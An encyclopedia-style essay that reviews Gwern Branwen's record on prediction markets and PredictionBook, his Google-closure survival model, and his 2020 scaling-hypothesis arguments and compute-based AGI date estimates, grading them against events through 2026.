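# Gwern Branwen's forecasting record and AI timelines

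## Betting markets and PredictionBook, 2003 to the mid-2010s

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer and independent researcher who publishes long essays on statistics, psychology, technology and artificial intelligence. Gwern has bet on prediction markets since 2003 and has logged thousands of forecasts in public. In 2020 Gwern argued that neural networks would keep becoming more intelligent as developers made them larger, a view called the scaling hypothesis. That argument is the main reason people now pay attention to Gwern's views on the future of AI. The older forecasts mostly concern elections, companies and films, but many of them can now be checked against what happened.

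Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people at most mental tasks, though definitions vary. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or another milestone will arrive. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

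### How to score a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins trades at 30 cents, the price implies that the candidate has roughly a 30% chance of winning. The estimate is rough because fees and traders' dislike of risk also affect prices.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. In *Track your calibration*, written when PredictionBook launched, Yudkowsky (2009) described the test for it as checking whether things a person rated at 70% happen seven times out of ten. PredictionBook was a public website where users recorded predictions with probabilities and later marked them right or wrong.

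Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who says 50% before every coin flip is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the next flip. The Brier score reflects both calibration and, to some extent, knowledge. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 70% to ten events and seven happen, the seven hits each score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the three misses each score 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster who gave 90% to the seven and 10% to the three would score 0.01. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

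### Twenty dollars in Iowa

In 2003 Gwern mailed a $20 check to the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), a small research market that capped accounts at $500. Gwern's essay *Prediction Markets* describes the trades and reproduces an edited log.

During the 2004 presidential campaign, the IEM price implied a chance below 40% that the Republicans would keep the White House. Gwern thought this absurd for a wartime incumbent, bought Republican shares and did well. In October, after the debates, Gwern sold them and bought John Kerry shares. George W. Bush won, and Gwern lost between $5 and $10, a quarter to a half of the original deposit. Gwern attributed the early profits to other traders' wishful thinking, and the loss to making the same mistake while living among people who were sure Kerry would win.

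For the 2008 race, Gwern bet against Republican candidates who looked hopeless until only John McCain was left, at 5 to 15 cents a share. Gwern reports selling those shares at 94 to 99 cents, for a gain of roughly 900%. But according to the log, Gwern sold twenty McCain shares at 94 cents in May 2008, and only five of them came from an order at 10 cents the previous December. The other fifteen came from $1 bundles, each with one share in every candidate, that Gwern bought in February and April 2008. By then the rest of a bundle sold for only 3 to 5 cents, so those fifteen shares effectively cost about 95 to 97 cents each and lost a little money. The profit on the cheap five was about $4. Gwern had also sold eight McCain shares during 2007 at 11 to 15 cents, before the price rose sharply.

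The account finished at $38. An $18 gain over several years on a handful of political contracts that tend to move together is very weak evidence of skill. Gwern also had few competitors. A mailing list that the IEM once exposed by accident held 292 addresses. A trader can also profit from a bad forecast. In 2007 Gwern considered a Republican chance of 30 to 40% far too low, bought ten shares at 33 cents and sold them in February 2008 at 51 cents. Barack Obama then won the election, and the shares paid nothing to anyone who still held them.

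### Kelly, Intrade and Bitcoin

To decide how much to stake, Gwern used the Kelly criterion, a formula for the fraction of a bankroll that makes it grow fastest over a long run of bets:

f = (o·p − (1 − p)) / o

Here f is the fraction of the bankroll to stake, o is the odds (dollars won per dollar staked) and p is the chance of winning. Gwern's page calls p the "edge", which usually means the bettor's advantage over the market price. With a 60% chance at even odds, f = (1 × 0.6 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.2, so the bettor stakes 20%. At seven to one, the same 60% gives (4.2 − 0.4) / 7, or about 54%, despite a 40% chance of losing. Overestimating p leads the bettor to stake too much. If the true chance at even odds is 50%, the correct stake is zero, but a bettor who believes it is 60% risks a fifth of the bankroll for no expected gain.

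Gwern tried this out in 2010 with $200 on Intrade, an Irish exchange with a wider range of contracts. The main trade was against California's Proposition 19, which would have legalized recreational marijuana. The market price was 49% and Gwern's estimate was about 30%. On those figures the formula allows a stake of about 39% of the bankroll; Gwern put in roughly 20%. In early October the price jumped to 76%. Gwern looked for a poll or other news to justify the jump, found none and kept the position, then closed it at 26% for a profit of $25.83 before the measure failed.

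Gwern did less well on Sarah Palin, giving a 90% chance that she would announce a run for president, but she never did. Gwern tentatively concluded that outcomes that depend on many people, such as a party's nomination, are easier to judge than one person's decision.

In January 2011 Intrade introduced a fee of $5 a month, so a $200 account had to earn 30% a year to break even. Gwern withdrew $218.16. Intrade stopped trading in March 2013, and Gwern admits having greatly overestimated its chances of survival.

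Gwern also treated Bitcoin as a kind of prediction market and called it the largest wager of them all. In 2011 Gwern estimated a 0.05% chance that Bitcoin would replace a sizable national currency, which would make each coin worth about $5,000. Gwern calculated an expected value of $25 a coin from these figures, but the correct result is $2.50. In February 2013 Gwern sold 5.79 coins at $31.50 because he needed cash. The price peaked at $266 that April.

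### The PredictionBook record

Gwern joined PredictionBook in July 2010 and became its principal user. "1001 PredictionBook Nights", a long section of the same essay, gives a total of more than 1,628 predictions, about 383 of which had outcomes, when the whole site held about 4,258. Many were other people's claims, which Gwern copied from Intrade, betting registries and comment threads. Others concerned elections, Bitcoin, Gwern's own writing projects and self-experiment results. More than 207 were about unreleased films and manga in the Japanese series *Evangelion*, and tested Gwern's theories about its plot.

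Gwern's method starts from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. To estimate the chance in 2011 of another nuclear accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima by the end of 2020, Gwern counted two in about 40 years, or one every 20. That gives roughly 40% over nine years, which Gwern would then adjust for safety improvements and aging plants. Someone influenced by the recent news might say 60%. Gwern next checks what a prediction implies about the present. Gwern once gave 3% to the claim that someone would reach the age of 130 by 2025, then realized that this person would already have to be 116, when the oldest living person was 115. Gwern also breaks a scenario into the events it requires. One user had put 80% on Obama winning re-election, Hillary Clinton brokering a two-state peace in the Middle East, and Clinton then becoming president. That scenario requires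 about six separate events, and if each had an 80% chance, the chance of all six would be only 26%.

How well did this work? A reading of the site's calibration graphs from around 2011 gives these figures:

| Stated probability | Came true, Gwern | Came true, all users |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 41% | 37% |
| 60–69% | 51% | 58% |
| 70–79% | 60% | 58% |
| 80–89% | 86% | 70% |
| 90–99% | 92% | 79% |
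| 100% | 93% | about 80% |

Gwern's probabilities above 80% were close to right and much better than the site's average, but those between 50% and 79% were about 14 points too high. Gwern, however, described the early predictions as underconfident between 60% and 90%. Gwern later admitted misreading the graphs, on which perfect calibration appears as a diagonal rather than a flat line, which may explain the discrepancy. Each figure could also be off by several points by chance, because there were only a few hundred outcomes across six bands.

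Another reason for caution is that, on unfamiliar subjects, Gwern mainly took the estimate other users had already entered and moved it 5 to 10 points towards 50%, on the theory that most people are overconfident. This improves calibration without any knowledge of the subject. If a crowd gives 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, its Brier score is 0.17. Someone who lowers the crowd's estimate to 80% scores 0.16 and has perfect calibration, although most of the information in that forecast came from the crowd.

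Dillon, in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analyzed 47,548 forecasts from across PredictionBook. Users who made a single prediction averaged a Brier score of 0.245, barely better than saying 50% every time. Moving their forecasts towards 50% by the ideal amount, which can only be known in hindsight, would have improved that to 0.220. Users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153, and the same correction would have improved their score only to 0.152. These results suggest that caution accounts for about a quarter of the gap between novices and regulars, and that the rest comes from knowledge or easier questions. Dillon reports averages for groups of users, so these figures don't measure Gwern's own accuracy.

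The choice of questions can greatly affect a forecaster's score. In Dillon's data, forecasts made more than five years ahead scored 0.140, better than the 0.162 for those made less than a year ahead. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an earlier analysis, found that accuracy on any one PredictionBook question improved as its deadline approached, but that this pattern disappeared in comparisons between questions. The likeliest explanation is that people asked easier questions about the far future. Gwern's log also contains easy questions. When somebody predicted a major earthquake within 20 kilometers of a particular line across Japan, Gwern gave it a 0% chance and remarked that easy predictions were relaxing. Forecasting a hundred coin flips at 50% gives an average score of 0.25. Adding a hundred forecasts at 99%, all of which come true, lowers the average to 0.125 without any gain in skill.

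A tournament is a better test because somebody else sets the questions. From 2011 to 2015 Gwern took part in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a competition to forecast world events run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Gwern finished 28th of 204 in an assigned group in the first season, 184th of 245 in the second and 41st of 343 in the fourth, but never found the results of the third. Gwern blames the poor second season on a clumsy new trading interface and a loss of interest. The first and fourth seasons put Gwern in roughly the top eighth of a group of volunteers and are the strongest evidence of general forecasting ability from these years.

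Gwern's list of weaknesses includes excessive optimism about people and about how long work takes. Other forecasters share the problem. *Calibration of a thousand predictions* describes a personal log with an average calibration error of 2.95 points. Adding 370 predictions about the forecaster's own behavior raised the error to 6.25.

The essay's list of personal bets includes little about AI. In 2016 Gwern offered to bet the economist Robin Hanson $1,000 against $100 that the first AI would not be an emulation of a human brain, but Hanson does not seem to have accepted. In 2024 Gwern bet an AI researcher $1,000 at even odds that Mira Murati would not be OpenAI's chief technology officer or hold a higher post there at the end of 2025, and won when Murati resigned in September 2024. Neither bet involves a date for AGI.

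The essay offers a way to think about dates for AI's arrival. A forecaster estimates how likely AI is ever to arrive and by when at the latest, then works out how much confidence should fall with each year that passes without it. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance of AI arriving within 50 years, spread evenly over that period, should be at 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%, after 25 years without it, a drop of only 13 points.

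### Predicting Google closures

Gwern's most complete numerical forecast from this period was *Predicting Google closures* (2013), which estimated which products Google would close next. Gwern began it out of annoyance after Google announced in March 2013 that it would close Google Reader, a service for following blogs.

A journalist had calculated that Google's closed products lasted 1,459 days on average. Gwern pointed out that this average leaves out every product still open, so it can't show whether an open product will close. Gwern compiled a list of 350 products, 123 of them closed, and applied survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics. If a product has run for six years and is still open, its lifespan is at least six years, and survival analysis can use that partial information. The estimated median lifespan was 2,824 days, almost twice the journalist's average.

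Gwern then fitted a Cox model, which assumes that each trait of a product multiplies its risk of closure by a fixed factor. Social networking products had about 1.9 times the risk of others. Products that made money directly had about 0.8 times the risk, though this effect could easily be chance. Products mentioned often on the web were more likely to survive, but Gwern distrusted this variable because the counts dated from April 2013, after many of the products had closed, and a closure can change how often people mention a product. The model was only modestly more accurate than guessing that every product was alive, which would have been right 65% of the time. When Gwern refitted the model on resampled data, it was right 68 to 73% of the time.

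Gwern turned the fitted curve into a forecast by dividing one survival rate by another. If 50% of similar products reach a given age and 20% survive at least five years past it, a product now at that age has a 40% chance of lasting another five years. Gwern published the results for 15 products next to personal guesses, and later added what had happened to the products by March 2018.

| Product | Model | Gwern's guess | Open in March 2018 |
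|---|---|---|---|
| AdSense | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Blogger | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| Gmail | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Search | 96% | 100% | Yes |
| Translate | 92% | 95% | Yes |
| Scholar | 92% | 85% | Yes |
| Alerts | 89% | 70% | Yes |
| Google+ | 79% | 85% | Yes |
| Analytics | 76% | 97% | Yes |
| Chrome | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| Calendar | 66% | 95% | Yes |
| Docs | 63% | 95% | Yes |
| Voice | 44% | 50% | Yes |
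| FeedBurner | 43% | 35% | Yes |
| Project Glass | 37% | 50% | No |

The model's Brier score on these outcomes is 0.083 and Gwern's is 0.074. Gwern gained most by recognizing that Google would not drop Docs or Calendar, which businesses depend on. But giving every product a 100% chance of surviving would have scored 0.067, better than both. Gwern's percentages imply about 12 survivors and the model's about 11, but 14 products survived.

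Fifteen products are too few to settle much, and the ranking depends on a single date. Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in April 2019, as The Next Web reported in *Average life of a dead Google product is just four years* (2019). If the deadline had been about a year later and nothing else had changed, Gwern would have scored 0.121, the model 0.122 and blanket optimism 0.133.

Gwern also expected perhaps 100 further closures by 2018. Abakcus' *Killed by Google*, which uses a different list of products, lists 71 from 2013 through 2017, so Gwern again seems to have been somewhat too pessimistic. Gwern had planned to refit the model on five more years of data but stopped collecting additions in June 2014.

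### For and against prediction markets

Gwern's experience with the IEM convinced him that market prices are usually accurate, and he began to check his own views against them by asking, "If I disagree, what special knowledge do I have?" Often he had none. Prediction markets also let people bet directly on what they know. A person who thinks traders overrate a presidential candidate could try to profit through energy stocks, but many other things affect the prices of those stocks. Gwern also likes the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of betting as a tax on bullshit, because a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest person.

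Gwern's experience on Intrade shows that wrong prices can persist when betting against them ties up too much money for too little return. This limits the usual reply to worries about price manipulation, repeated in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), that anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by taking the other side. To sell a contract at 10%, a trader had to leave the other 90% of the payout on deposit, without interest, until the question closed. Betting against four or five far-fetched events would have tied up half of Gwern's account for a tiny return. In October 2011, Intrade's prices implied an 11% chance that Japan would announce a nuclear weapon by the end of that year, 15% by the end of 2012 and 5% by the end of 2013, even though the probability cannot fall as the period gets longer.

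A single miss cannot show that an 80% price was wrong, because events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Yet Fortune's *Why Intrade failed* (2013) suggests that Intrade's biggest failure was its 80% price on the Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health care law, which the court upheld.

Gwern's deeper complaint is that very few questions have liquid markets, and that relying on markets had narrowed Gwern's sense of what predictions are for. On PredictionBook, anyone could enter a forecast about the next century without locking up money for decades. But judging was looser because any user could mark any question right or wrong, and nobody lost money by being mistaken.

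## From doubt to the scaling hypothesis, 2004 to 2020

While betting on elections, Gwern also followed an argument about AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued that once computers matched the brain's processing power, researchers would find a neural network design that matched its abilities. Until then, they argued, AI research was close to futile. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on brain cells, that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, later updated Moravec and Kurzweil's figures on a blog and added dates.

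In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation with a podcaster, Gwern recalls dismissing as "magical thinking" the idea that buying a supercomputer would make the right algorithm appear. Algorithms seemed to require deep mathematical insight. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* dates this skepticism to 2004, when nobody had a general algorithm that simply got better with more computing power.

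The objection was reasonable, because a forecast about hardware does not explain where the ideas will come from. Gwern later answered that they come from trial and error. Small choices in a network's design can decide whether it works at all, so a researcher with only enough computing power for a few attempts will probably fail and give up. One with more can keep trying, and can work out why a design succeeds after finding it. Gwern thinks many researchers missed this because published papers present discoveries as the product of insight and leave out the trial and error.

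The essay cites the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who tried to train a neural network as a graduate student in about 1981. It ran for a night and a day without learning the task, and Norvig went back to other methods. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics processor (GPU) could do the same arithmetic in under a millisecond. Norvig considers computing power the biggest difference between then and now, but also credits larger datasets and several improvements in training methods.

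Moravec had also explained why progress would look slow at first. Supercomputers would be powerful enough for AI long before they were cheap, but their owners would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. In 1998 Moravec expected such machines to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s.

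### From AlexNet to GPT-2

Gwern began to take the argument seriously after AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained in 2012 on two consumer GPUs with a list price of $500 each. Over the next few years, Gwern noticed that researchers kept using larger networks, more data and more GPUs, and that the same kind of network kept succeeding on new problems. Gwern describes a growing sense, rather than a single moment of conversion, that the world looked more like Moravec's picture of it than his own.

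Gwern thought people read too much into AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards such as winning a game. When large reinforcement learning projects then failed to solve hard problems outside games, Gwern suspected that his own expectations had also been too optimistic.

OpenAI's GPT models removed that doubt. They suggested that a network could first learn about the world by predicting large amounts of text, and that a little reinforcement learning could then direct it towards particular tasks. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned), could summarize a passage when prompted. Gwern remembers seeing this and wondering, "do we live in their world?"

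### GPT-3 as the test

In the interview, Gwern calls GPT-3 "the crucial test". OpenAI announced it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. If scaling did not work, a model that much larger should still have been unimpressive.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested the models on new tasks without further training. The prompt contained either an instruction alone or worked examples, usually 10 to 100. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous record of 68%. The example format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but improved GPT-3's by 10%, so the ability to learn from examples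 in a prompt, which OpenAI had not specifically designed the network to have, seemed to appear as models grew.

The results were uneven. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 36.6%. Gwern recalls people on Twitter citing such results as proof that scaling worked badly, and he wrote the essay partly out of anger at those people.

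GPT-3 surprised Gwern too. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters. He also thought that several earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, showed the scaling curves starting to bend, so that going past about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. His public bet on scaling therefore came after the decisive result. Patel introduces him as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming. That fairly describes how quickly he grasped what GPT-3 implied, but he did not forecast GPT-3. In the essay, he also concedes that on the scaling hypothesis, "I was wrong and they were right."

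### Why predicting text might require understanding

According to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find a network design that can keep growing, then train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data. More sophisticated behavior would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data at once.

Gwern's tentative explanation is that a large network contains a vast number of smaller possible solutions, and that training favors whichever is easiest. With little data, memorizing is often easiest, because a network can store thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take. But it can't store every sum in a large part of the internet, so with enough data the general method becomes more compact. Gwern describes the underlying questions as heavily debated.

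The argument about text prediction starts from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Gwern's figures for the stages of learning are illustrative and come from watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" and that spaces come every few letters can reduce this loss to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to between 3 and 4, although the output is still gibberish. The loss falls below 3 as the model learns which words often occur together, such as "Washington" and "Jefferson". At about 2 bits, the model has learned enough about word order and facts to write meaningful sentences, such as one stating that Jefferson was president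 after Washington.

From there the improvements in loss become tiny, but the abilities behind them become more important. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds loses one bit on that choice. In a sentence of about 73 characters, that adds only 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, reduces the average loss even less. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that closing the last gap requires everything the model still lacks, including causal reasoning and an understanding of people's motives. A model that predicted every text as well as a person could, by definition, do any job that consists of writing text.

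Gwern admits that he had never found this argument convincing and that it felt like a magic trick. Other theoretical routes to AI also work on paper but need computers larger than the universe. A model might need more text than exists to learn to reason, or a network too large to build. Its design might be incapable of abstraction and stop improving. Or it might keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts, without learning to reason.

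GPT-3 weakened the first few of these doubts, because researchers had built a network that kept improving when trained on available text. The last is harder to dismiss. Loss is an average, so a model that knows far more names and dates than any person could match the human average while reasoning worse. Gwern's conclusion follows only if the model matches people on every text, including the rare ones that require careful thought, and matching the human average doesn't establish that.

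### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted such formulas to many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as each of the three grew, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. The paper also advised putting most extra compute into larger models rather than more data, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects to the development of models as large as GPT-3.

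Gwern's essay uses a version of the formula from the GPT-3 paper:

Loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%.

Gwern asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear when they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." GPT-3's loss was predictable, since the formula Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 gives a loss of about 1.76 for the compute GPT-3 used. But nobody had a way to translate a loss into a list of abilities.

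### The 2027 and 2038 calculation

Gwern considers a successor with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. The formula predicts that its loss would be 1.24, about 28% lower than GPT-3's. Gwern compares this with the drop from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, a fall of roughly half, and asks what another 30% might bring.

That comparison seems to mix two units. Gwern gets 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, which was about 10, so his figure is in bits. Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and the GPT-3 curve continues theirs. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, which matches what their formula gives for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The fall to 1.73 was therefore about a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's case, because the next thousandfold increase would then bring a slightly larger percentage improvement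 than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had impressed him so much.

In a footnote, Gwern estimates when a model might predict text as well as a person. He assumes that GPT-3's loss is about twice the human level, which puts people at about 0.86. According to the formula, reaching that takes 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern then dates this in two ways:

- If the compute behind the largest models doubles every 3.4 months, 2.2 million is 22 doublings, which takes 6.3 years and ends in 2027.
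- If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the same run would cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months, the price falls to about $1 billion in 2038.

The two dates are 11 years apart mostly because the methods make different assumptions about spending. The first assumes that budgets keep growing at an extraordinary rate, while the second assumes that the run doesn't happen until its cost falls to $1 billion. By the second method's figures, a developer willing to pay $100 billion could do the run in about 2029.

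Gwern introduced the calculation with the words "If we irresponsibly extrapolate" and added that most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break down soon, so it would be unfair to score 2027 as a forecast of human-level AI. The calculation is still worth checking because it shows how much such a date depends on its assumptions.

The smallest problem is arithmetic. 2.2 million is 21 doublings, which take just under six years and end in 2026.

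The human level of 0.86 is a much bigger problem. Gwern had almost no data on how well people predict text, and the data he had measured perplexity, not loss. On LAMBADA, for instance, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them, against an unsourced claim by OpenAI that people score between 1 and 2. Gwern inferred that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, then halved its loss to get 0.86. But perplexity is an exponential function of loss, so halving one does not halve the other. If people have half GPT-3's perplexity, their loss is 1.04, and by the formula, matching them would take only about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly one-fiftieth of Gwern's figure.

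The formula also predicts that the loss approaches zero as compute grows, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later fitted a scaling law with a constant term, below which the loss cannot fall however large the model or dataset. If that constant is above 0.86, no amount of compute will lower the loss to Gwern's target.

Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that their trends must level off. Their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at a loss of about 1.7, and they expected the trends to break down at or before that point. They considered these numbers uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Even so, GPT-3's training compute was already within a factor of three of the estimated breaking point, and Gwern's calculation extends to about 800,000 times the compute at that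 point.

### How much compute developers have used

Gwern's target is about 7 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's compute but only about 1/1,400 of the target.

| | Times GPT-3's compute | Operations | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.73 |
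| GPT-4 | 67 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.42 |
| Gwern's thousandfold successor | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.24 |
| Grok 4 | 1,600 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.22 |
| Human level, at half GPT-3's perplexity | 42,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.04 |
| Human level, as Gwern assumed | 2.2 million | 7 × 10²⁹ | 0.86 |

The losses for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are calculated from the 2020 formula, not measured. Some of the compute for recent models goes into later stages of training, which the formula doesn't cover.

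The compute figures are estimates as well, since many developers don't publish them. For some models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Companies may also have done larger runs that they haven't disclosed. But even a secret run ten times the size of Grok 4's would fall short of Gwern's target by a factor of about 140.

The shortfall arose mainly because the 3.4-month trend, which would have multiplied compute by more than 11 every year, did not last. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, a 2.2-millionfold increase would take about nine years, until 2029. Growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although its total spending on research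 computing was rising.

Data centers under construction would not close the gap by 2027. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of that year. At 225 runs a month, the site would need about 12 years to perform 7 × 10²⁹ operations, or about three months to reach the lower target of 1.3 × 10²⁸.

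## The forecasts of 2020 and 2022 against events up to 2026

The calculation about 2027 was only a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the main text, Gwern forecast that models would keep improving as they got larger, and argued that models 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 were worth building. He also thought that Google's AI labs lacked the conviction to compete with OpenAI, that an arms race was unlikely and that people might be overestimating Chinese AI. His forecasts about the technology were much more accurate than those about companies and countries.

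### Gains from scale

DeepMind provided an early test when it trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, on the same amount of text. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared Gopher with five smaller versions and with other developers' models. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

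The gains were smaller in logic and mathematics. In abstract algebra, Gopher got 25% of the four-option questions right, no better than guessing, while a version one-fortieth its size got 28%. On many datasets, Gopher's loss was also clearly higher than the trend from the smaller versions predicted. Rae and colleagues could not tell whether they had trained Gopher too little or the trend itself was bending.

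Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, provided evidence for the first explanation in 2022. Their model Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters, but it was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher and outperformed it with about the same compute. This supported Gwern's claim that more compute would bring more ability, but not his suggestion that developers should go straight to trillions of parameters.

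GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used roughly 67 times GPT-3's compute and scored 86.4% on MMLU, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Grok 4 passed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in 2025. Demand suggests that models of this size were worth building. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Scale doesn't account for all of the progress, because developers also improved their training data and came to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

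### Google, DeepMind and the arms race

Gwern argued that Google Brain and DeepMind, then separate labs under the same parent company, had the hardware, money and people to build a rival to GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling. He thought that Google Brain cared too much about products, and that DeepMind expected to reach AGI by reproducing the brain one module at a time, which might take another decade or two. On October 26, 2020, he noted that no new model had exceeded even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

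That evidence was out of date within about two months. Rae and colleagues date Gopher to December 2020 and report that DeepMind collected the web pages for its training data that November. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced the model to the public a year later, on December 8, 2021. Until then, outsiders could easily mistake DeepMind's silence for a lack of interest. After the AI company Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, Gwern still argued that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling, even though DeepMind already had a model larger than GPT-3.

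Gwern later acknowledged that both labs had moved a long way towards scaling, and that DeepMind had done so fairly quickly. His case was stronger for the years before GPT-3. *Book review*, a discussion of a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, agrees that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. But by the end of 2020 DeepMind had either changed its mind or was willing to spend heavily on an idea it still doubted. Either way, Gwern's account of its beliefs was a poor basis for predicting what it would do.

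The essay's introduction also calls it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In 2021 the Israeli company AI21 released a model with 178 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion. Google followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion. Competition became far more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google merged its two labs in 2023 to work on Gemini. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for this work, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

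Gwern's forecast was therefore wrong, though it looked reasonable for about the first year. Further down, the essay includes the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, with the answer "Roughly, yes" in a note from October 2025. The introduction still describes an arms race as unlikely, with no correction.

The claim about China is harder to grade, because Gwern said only that Chinese AI "may be overestimated", without saying by whom or by how much. He argued that easy money for surveillance and online shopping drew effort away from general AI. In 2022 he added that samples from Chinese models were mostly underwhelming and that government policy was damaging the technology industry, although he worried that some research was becoming secret. The leading models of the next two years were American. As of December 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, some months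 behind the best American ones. Anyone who expected China to lead by now overestimated it, but ignoring Chinese labs because of Gwern's remark would have been a larger mistake.

### How well the experts did

In much of the essay, Gwern attacks AI experts for having no coherent model of progress, making no numerical predictions that could prove wrong and learning nothing from their failures. Two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace make it possible to check these claims. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the surveys against events up to 2023.

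In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates and probabilities for 32 milestones, so at least some experts did make predictions that could be proved wrong. Alexander found that their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did. The only outcome outside their 90% range was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been almost sure it would do by then.

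Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the new median dates, and none arrived late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Respondents also predicted that AI would master poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

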